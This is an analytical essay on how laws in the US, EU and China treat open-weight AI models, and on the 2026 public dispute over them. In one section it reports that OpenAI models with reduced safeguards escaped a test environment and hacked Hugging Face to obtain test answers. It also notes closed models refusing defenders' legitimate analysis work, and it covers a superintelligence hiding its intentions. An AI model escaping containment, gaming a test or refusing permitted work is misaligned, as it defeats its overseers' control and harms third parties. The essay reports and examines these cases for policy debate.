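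Releasing a model's weights publicly most weakens a rule that forbids individuals to possess or run it, because everyone would have to obey the rule and police could detect a breach only by searching private computers. A law against a harmful act applies whichever model was used. For example, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But police usually enforce such laws after the harm is done, which is tolerable for many crimes but not for causing a pandemic.

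### What SB 1047 would have required

The best-known dispute over these questions concerned SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Opponents said it would end open-source AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would make developers reluctant to build on models that might later disappear.

The first version of the bill gave open-source developers some reason to worry. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on computers within a person's custody or control. Some readers took this to include copies that other people had downloaded, which no developer could shut down. The first version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, even if its training used less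 computation. This clause was meant to account for better algorithms, but it would have brought cheaper models under the law as methods improved.

Wiener amended the bill several times. The final text applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it dropped the clause on similar performance. It limited the shutdown duty to training runs and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on strangers' computers. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In August the legislature removed a planned regulator and the criminal penalty for false statements to it, and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care".

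Suppose Meta had trained a covered model under the bill's final text and published the weights, and a hobbyist had then spent $1,000 removing its refusals. The hobbyist would have had no duties, and Meta would not have had to shut down the hobbyist's copy. But before publishing, Meta would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor cheap modified copies like this one would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage. The bill forbade release if that risk was unreasonable.

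The claim that SB 1047 would ban open source was wrong, because no open-weight model of the time was large enough for the bill to cover. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. Opponents had a point about future models, since a developer who publishes weights can't rely on filters or monitoring and would have found it harder to show the reasonable care the bill required. For a sufficiently dangerous model with removable safeguards, that requirement could have amounted to a ban on publishing. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues later did, might have satisfied the requirement.

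Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures make that objection look stronger now.

### Laws in force in Europe, California and New York

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that developers of closed models must provide to regulators and customers. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

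The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Llama would probably not qualify. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which excludes nearly all hobbyists.

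The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, a recall order can only stop the provider from distributing them.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year after the veto of SB 1047. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with revenues over $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model and must tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models or ban the publication of weights. The duty to describe how a company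 protects its weights applies only to unreleased weights.

SB 53 also addresses marginal risk. A danger does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", according to the text on Counsel Stack, which republishes statutes. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open model, to show that its own model adds no danger. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next.

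New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenues over $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like SB 53, the act relies on disclosure and does not forbid publishing weights, so neither law would have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet. The objection that limits come too late does not apply to either law, because a report on a new model is useful no matter which older models people already have.

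### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte with sponsors from both parties. It has three tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, would have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to pay a licensed outside body for continuing assessments. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would override closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

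The bill has no exemption for open weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for months would then have to publish a new report before or when it published the weights, but it would not need permission. Most of the open-source community would have no duties under the bill, because it defines a frontier developer by the amount of computation used in training. The definition could be clearer about people who fine-tune another company's frontier model, since it adds the computation from the original training to that of later modifications, but the more natural reading excludes a hobbyist who used very little computation.

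Officials could raise the bill's threshold but never lower it. When reviewing it, they would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model with today's frontier abilities would fall below the threshold within months, and the law would cover it only if Congress acted again.

The strongest power in the bill is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part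 on its outputs.

Such an order would be most useful against open weights before publication, when it could stop the release. Afterwards it would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them, possibly including a hosting platform, but not a stranger who had downloaded the file and acted alone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", which is a fair description except for this power.

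The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) revives the shutdown duty from SB 1047 and avoids the earlier confusion. It would require companies that run a model, offer it through a hosted service or interface, and earn at least $500 million a year from it to be able to stop the model, cut off users and shut it down. A company that only published weights would not be covered, and the bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A large cloud service that made enough money from Kimi K3 would have to be able to switch off its own copy. Officials would update the definitions every year and have to consider how companies make weights available, so the scope could change.

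Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, argued for it by pointing to closed models. His office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) recounts that models had escaped an OpenAI test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A shutdown duty makes sense for closed models because the company controls the machines they run on.

Neither bill had become law by early December. Both reached the House on 23 July 2026, and as of early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only that bill's referral to two committees. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had come to the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block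 unsafe models*). But in September, Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Federal policy meanwhile relied on cooperation. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a June order from President Trump that lets developers choose whether to submit new models for a security review, so a developer can avoid the review by declining it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it.

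### Chinese policy

American and European rules can only partly control open weights, because Chinese companies publish the leading ones. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in US interstate or foreign commerce, which could include China's Moonshot. In practice, a US court can fine a company's American business or order American platforms to remove its models, but users can still download them from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

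China regulates AI services much more strictly than it regulates the publication of weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all providers must keep illegal content out. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers who built on another company's model were also to use one that the authorities had on file. A government can restrict commercial use of a model that anyone can download, because a public service has a known operator.

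The Chinese government has mostly encouraged open-source AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for support for open-source communities, and China's plan for global AI governance, published that July, promoted open source internationally. Open models also help Chinese companies win foreign users. But a government safety framework from September 2025 also discussed the risks of open models, including misuse and flaws that spread to systems built on them. China already requires companies to get a licence before exporting certain listed technologies, and the government could add model weights to that list if it decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

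A ban in the US alone would leave the open-weight frontier to Chinese developers. A joint US-Chinese limit would cover most of the companies able to train frontier models, and both governments have reason to fear hackers and terrorists who can use them. No such agreement exists. But whether Chinese developers keep releasing weights depends on policy that Beijing can change, so their releases are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that someone else will always publish.

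### Whether weights are speech

A US ban on publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

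The nearest precedents are software cases. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the First Amendment protects source code, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but let the law restrict it because of what the program did.

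Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas a training process produces weights, and nobody can read an idea directly from them. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, as they do with data. If courts followed *Corley*, the government could probably restrict weights because of what they can do, if it had a strong reason and did not restrict more than necessary.

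Whether a licensing system is enforceable also depends on its design. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge must promptly review the decision. The FRONTIER Act partly fits this model. It would give a developer a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, with a decision within 30 days of the request. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. Limits on chips and training runs raise fewer of these problems, since they do not stop anyone from publishing something that already exists.

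### The rules set against the four claims

The table shows how each of the four claims behind "it is too late" applies to the main kinds of rule.

| Rule | Nobody can recall published weights | Someone else will build it | Nobody can enforce the limit | One more release adds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Irrelevant | Partly right, as China develops its own chips | Wrong for new chips, partly right for those already sold | Irrelevant |
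| Ceiling on training computation | Irrelevant | Strong unless the US and China both take part | Wrong for the largest runs at first, increasingly right as algorithms improve | Right only if the ceiling is below the level of public models |
| Tests and reports before release | A reason for the rule | Weak, since the reports are useful anyway | Wrong for large companies with business in the country | The tests can check this |
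| Ban on publishing weights above a set capability | A reason to act before release, decisive afterwards | Strong if foreign developers keep publishing | Mostly wrong at home, though US courts might strike down the ban | Decisive where an equal model is already public |
| Removal from hosting platforms | Right, so removal only reduces access | Strong where substitutes are easy to find | Wrong for the main platforms, right for private copies | Often right for general models |
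| Customer checks and shutdown duties for cloud services | Irrelevant to copies on rented machines | Partly right, as customers can go abroad | Wrong for very large models, right for small ones at home | Irrelevant |
| Ban on possessing a published model | Decisive | Irrelevant | Decisive in most cases | Irrelevant |
| Laws against harmful acts | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Partly right, as police must find the offender | Irrelevant |

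## The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, US officials were considering a limit on using AI models from a particular country, which none of these laws contains. Moonshot had just introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Most of the American technology industry joined the argument that followed, much of which was about bans that almost nobody had proposed.

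### Talk of limits on Chinese models

On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI without banning it. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology.

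The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that foreign developers were "stealing from our great companies" through distillation and that the government could impose sanctions on them. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) doubted the accusation. Several people he had spoken to could not see how Moonshot had found the time, since Fable 5 had only recently come out and had been offline for part of the time since.

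The "too late" objection is strong against a ban on American businesses using Kimi K3, because criminals could still download the model's weights. Such a ban could reduce the risk that companies come to depend on a Chinese supplier for sensitive work, but it would do very little to prevent the hacking and biological attacks that safety advocates usually have in mind.

### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July a group of companies published an open letter asking the US government to support open-weight models. The number of signatories grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 that day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including OpenAI. Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. Willison reported 235 on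 2 August, and a later copy on Microsoft's website lists 273, including Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a small firm build on an advanced model without training one, keep its data to itself and change suppliers. On safety, they accept the central fact behind the "too late" objection and add a step to the argument. Their reasoning, with the unstated premises filled in, is roughly as follows.

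1. Once a developer releases weights, it can't control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.
2. Attackers use advanced AI.
3. Defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
4. Closed models do not reliably give defenders what they need.
5. Wide access helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.
6. So governments should not prohibit open weights.

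The signatories state the first three premises outright. For the fourth, they note that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They imply the fifth by claiming that open models broaden defensive capability.

This argument is better than the everyday one because it concludes that defenders should have any model attackers will have anyway, not that limits are futile. It is convincing for a model already in circulation, since keeping Kimi K3 from a hospital's security team would not take it away from anyone attacking the hospital. It is less convincing for a model that only its developer has, because attackers don't have it yet. Publishing the weights would give the model to attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas the developer could give it to defenders first, as Anthropic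 did with Mythos Preview.

The signatories also ask officials to avoid "premature restrictions", and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The companies are therefore saying it is too early for limits, whereas the hobbyist says it is too late. The two views are consistent if they are about different models. But the signatories' first premise makes waiting risky, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it has demonstrably done serious harm, and officials could then restrict only its successors.

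The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Many programmers can read the same source code and spot a mistake in it, but nobody can read a list of weights that way. Outsiders can still run experiments on open weights, and work on filtering by EleutherAI and others shows that some of these experiments are valuable. That supports publishing models for researchers to study, but it doesn't establish that publishing the most capable model makes the public safer.

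### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The idea of barring American businesses from Chinese models had prompted the letter, and Amodei, like the signatories, rejected it, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

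His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether weights are public doesn't affect that danger, since the government might train its most dangerous model in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will not behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use and can't take them back.

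Amodei disputed the fifth premise. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gave biology as the main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. He compared this to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up vaccines against COVID-19.

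Suppose defenders get a closed model six months before attackers get an equally capable open one. If the model finds software flaws that take three months to fix, defenders finish with three months to spare. If it makes it possible to create a disease that takes two years to build a defence against, people are exposed for 18 months. Giving defenders the open weights as well would shorten those 18 months only if the weights let them make and distribute vaccines faster. The same premise can therefore hold for software and fail for biology, and Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions case by case.

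Instead of a ban, he proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its own chips would normally allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities.

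All three apply before anyone publishes a model. Nobody can recall weights afterwards, but that is not an objection to these measures. The third, testing, is the hardest. Amodei said that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's agreement, which he thought possible for biological weapons because preventing them is also in China's interest. He did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If the developer may not release it, failing the test amounts to a ban on that model, though not on open weights as a category. That rule would be defensible, but it explains why the statement did not reassure open-source developers.

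### Distillation and the charge of hypocrisy

Masnick objected that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking for limits on what makes open models good. He compared distillation to reading. In his description, a developer compares its model's answer to a question with a stronger model's answer, then adjusts its model. He considered it absurd for AI companies to call this theft after training on whatever text they could find, and noted that Anthropic had paid a large settlement to authors over pirated books. He also warned that restrictions would leave the next generation of software dependent on Chinese models, much as today's internet depends on the open-source operating system Linux.

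The charge of hypocrisy is fair if the case against distillation is about property. It has less force against Amodei's argument about capability, that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Masnick did not really contradict this, since he also expected distilled models to remain well behind. He disputed whether a shorter gap is a harm that justifies sanctions.

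The letter's signatories and Amodei disagreed less about distillation than their public quarrel suggested. The signatories defended it as a common technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern and should be handled through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei endorsed those frameworks in his reply. Neither side gave a clear test for distinguishing a research group that uses a model's answers to check its own work from a company that collects millions of answers to copy the model.

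The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a position between the two camps in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The paper says the security concern is sound in principle and that an exemption for smaller developers is the right structure. It adds that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI laboratories should not be the only ones setting the threshold. It says most disputes over distillation will probably depend on contracts, which bind only people who agreed to the terms.

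### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Three days before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

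Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model as the cause. Hugging Face found no sign that the attack had altered any public models or datasets.

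Defenders of open models took the incident as evidence that closed developers are dangerous too. The models were closed and run by a leading laboratory, OpenAI, and according to Mishcon de Reya, it took the company about ten days to identify the problem. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI's cooperation afterwards but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

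Safety advocates took the incident as confirmation of their long-standing warning that a capable system told to reach a goal might seize resources its makers never meant it to use. The economist Paul Novosad, who said he had enjoyed mocking the "doomers" for their bad predictions, conceded that this event went almost exactly as they had predicted. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led Epoch to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack requiring this level of skill.

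Both readings are right. The incident is strong evidence against the view that dangerous models are safe as long as only a few responsible companies have them. It doesn't support the view that limits are pointless, because one company still held the models and could have been subject to rules on how it trains and tests them. It also doesn't show that publishing such a model would have been safer. OpenAI had to reduce the safeguards to run its test, and anyone with the weights could try to do the same.

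### Which defenders get the best models

The incident was also the best evidence for the letter's fourth premise. Closed American models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attacker's code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking models' restrictions had been reduced, while those on the defenders' tools were still in place. Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

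OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cyber defence. A closed developer can therefore meet such a need, but Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, did not have that access when it was under attack. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software would probably wait longer for access.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and is known online as antirez, made this case against Amodei. He wrote that maintainers outside the special access programmes miss flaws they could otherwise find, while attackers with money can get access to frontier models or train open ones further. He nevertheless thought AI could wipe out humanity, and wanted an international safety organisation with experts from all over the world, because no single company should judge whether its own model is safe enough. He also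 wanted anyone considering a slowdown to count the patients whom faster medical research could have saved.

He ranked open weights as the least serious of the dangers. He argued that the first serious accident would more likely happen inside a frontier laboratory, during testing or through an employee's mistake. Closed weights are only a few terabytes of data, he said, so an insider with the wrong goals could leak them. He said that developers of open models, by contrast, publish after testing and after comparable closed models have been available for some time.

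The leak argument is a good reason for stricter security at laboratories but a weaker reason to publish weights. Publishing them guarantees that they become public, whereas unpublished weights might never leak, and a thief might keep them private. Testing before release is also less routine than Sanfilippo assumed, since DeepSeek and Alibaba presented nothing comparable to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

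Anthropic had itself used a version of the defenders' argument in June, when the US government's export order led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company objected that similar abilities were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web saw the same reasoning in the July letter, but added that Anthropic could reply that it had asked to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is different from giving everyone a permanent copy.

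Still, the June order showed that a trusted access programme doesn't protect defenders who depend on a hosted model from losing it overnight, even when neither they nor the company that runs it is at fault. Open weights protect them against that loss.

### Dissidents and models that no one can switch off

Hosted models are dangerous for some people even when they work. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest at her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. She may also lack a bank card the company accepts. A model on her own machine avoids these problems, and nobody can cut her off from it.

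Alex Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation. The activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He complains that groups working to ban or pause AI ignore the difference between open and closed models.

This is one of the strongest objections to a broad limit on open weights, because neither cheaper hosted models nor better-run companies would resolve it. It is much weaker against a limit on only the most capable models. Gladstein says that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the personal agents activists need, and a dissident has no data centre to run Kimi K3 on. The narrower limit would still leave her the models her laptop can run, at least until small models became capable enough to be covered.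 An advocate who cares about dissidents therefore has a reason to define the threshold by a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, rather than by general ability.

Gladstein also asks why top American AI companies and officials oppose open weights. By the time he wrote, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, and the White House was describing its policy as strong support for open weights.

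### Waiting for a first harm

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in August, took neither side. He doubted that open weights would remain sustainable in the long run, but did not want safety advocates to use up their political influence on a ban they would not get. Since he expected governments to act after a first disaster anyway, he thought advocates should push for early action only where acting after a disaster would be too late.

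He thought a takeover by superintelligent AI met that condition, because a system clever enough to succeed would hide its intentions until it was ready. He didn't think criminal hacking met it, because some attacks would succeed, companies would lose billions of dollars, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He was also less worried than Amodei about biological attacks, partly because the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, though a median is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe.

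Alexander also favored patience because open weights are the only way a person can truly own an AI, which he thought might decide whether people enter an economy run on AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Defenders of open models might yet prevent even a small disaster, and although he would be shocked if they did, he thought they deserved the chance to try. He asked advocates whose other policies would harm open models to admit it openly.

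Alexander's plan requires the first harm to be visible, limited and alarming enough to produce action. The Hugging Face incident was visible and limited. Members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but Congress had not passed it by December, and the White House soon exempted American open models from its new tests. The harm may have been too small to set off the reaction Alexander expects, or that reaction may not come until many people are hurt.

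### Mowshowitz on why open frontier models cannot be safe

Zvi Mowshowitz drew that second conclusion in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter published in the days after the letter. He expected misuse to cause smaller disasters before anyone lost control of AI altogether, but feared that governments would not respond in earnest until something catastrophic happened or people were seriously hurt.

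Under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", Mowshowitz argues that users can easily remove any restriction from a model whose weights they have, so publishing the weights is dangerous once a model is capable enough to be dangerous without restrictions. He allows that people can reasonably disagree about where that level lies, and says that it has turned out higher than he expected. He also accepts that someone may judge a release worth the danger.

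"Nothing" is too strong if it covers everything a developer might do before release. Filtering training data has worked fairly well in biology, although only on small models so far. In hacking, the evidence favours Mowshowitz, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still strong at hacking despite Moonshot's attempt to limit that ability.

He expected open models to reach the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. People would therefore have to repair enough software in time, suffer the attacks, or make the open models safe, and he considered the last impossible. It took closer to three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests.

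Mowshowitz also disputed a common objection to limits, raised by Howard, that they would require surveillance of everyone's computers. He thinks unrestricted release would lead to that surveillance. A state that discovers that any citizen can use a model to threaten the country will not tolerate it, and since it can't recall the weights, it will watch the people who might run them, so holding back the model would have left everyone freer. This argument depends on models becoming that dangerous, but if they do, an enforceable rule for a few developers is surely less intrusive than one for every owner of a computer.

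He mentions a compromise in which a developer lets researchers examine a model's weights on the developer's own machines, without putting a copy online. That would preserve some of the benefits of openness for safety research, but it would not give Gladstein's dissidents the privacy they need, and the weights might still leak.

### Who profits

Nearly everyone in the dispute stood to make money if their side won. Free models benefit companies that sell chips or computing services, because a company gains when the products its customers buy alongside its own become cheaper. According to AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026), open models widen demand for NVIDIA's hardware beyond a handful of leading developers. In the same post that announced the purchase of Hugging Face, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had coauthored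 the letter. Other signatories rent out servers or invest in start-ups that would rather not pay for closed models.

Mowshowitz called the signatures cheap talk because signing obliged nobody to publish anything. He quoted critics who sarcastically asked when NVIDIA would open-source its graphics drivers and Microsoft would open-source Windows.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, had released no open ones, and would lose customers to cheap alternatives. If Moonshot did distil Fable, Anthropic was also the injured party. The investor Bill Gurley said open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy, and David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

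These motives justify checking each side's claims, but not rejecting them. Some participants had less to gain. EleutherAI, which signed the letter, is a non-profit, and Alexander and Mowshowitz don't sell models. The best evidence on the factual questions comes from testers such as the AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models or rent out chips.

### From August to December 2026

The companies behind the letter got much of what they wanted. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for voluntary pre-release testing that excluded American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might come under review later if they became much more capable.

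The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since testing a model before release matters most when the release cannot be undone. The exemption made little difference to safety that summer, when American open models were well behind the frontier. The leading open models were Chinese, and the framework did not cover those either.

Limits on Chinese models came more slowly than the talk in July had suggested. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. That month Anthropic took measures of its own, such as stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped some of them extract the model's reasoning.

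In November Huang resigned from NVIDIA over a personal scandal. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that his departure could weaken open models and strengthen their closed rivals. NVIDIA's board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate him. People who spoke to Reuters said President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models.

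By then the political argument in Washington was mostly about whose open models Americans should use. The administration was considering a rule requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and to give American open-model developers more computing power. Neither of the chairs' proposals would stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, and the second would probably lead to more capable open models.

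## What the non-expert objection claims and which expertise counts

The dispute over open weights was also about whom to believe. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In an October 2026 interview, he said that many people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Three years earlier, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that people who call AI unsafe "are naive" and "have no idea". He compared AI with jet engines, saying that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to fail, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise".

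Someone who says that safety advocates are not experts may mean that the advocates should have no say, that their word deserves little weight, or that their proposals contain technical mistakes. People often treat these claims as one, although each needs different evidence.

### Standing, credibility and mistakes

In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries, who once worked for the open-source software company Red Hat, questions the advocates' standing. He accepts that people may believe in an AI apocalypse, but he does not want "Chicken Littles deciding policy for the rest of us". He sees no need to answer their arguments on the merits.

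Rejecting a proposal because its advocates are not experts is an ad hominem, an argument about the speaker instead of what the speaker said. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines whether a PauseAI volunteer or an engineer points it out. People in a democracy also don't have to prove their expertise before asking for a law.

Jeffries relies on much the same freedom himself. "I don't need a Phd to create a breakthrough in AI," he writes, and he praises a self-taught programmer who built a self-driving car in a garage. He could answer that people can test a car without taking its builder's word, but can't test a forecast of extinction. That distinction is fair and matters for how far to trust the forecast, but it doesn't determine who may speak.

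Credibility matters most when listeners cannot check a claim for themselves. Jeffries complains that one prominent advocate puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 95% with no formula or statistical model behind the number. Without one, listeners have little to rely on except the advocate's judgement, so they can reasonably ask how good it is. They can just as reasonably ask this about LeCun, who also had no formula when he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

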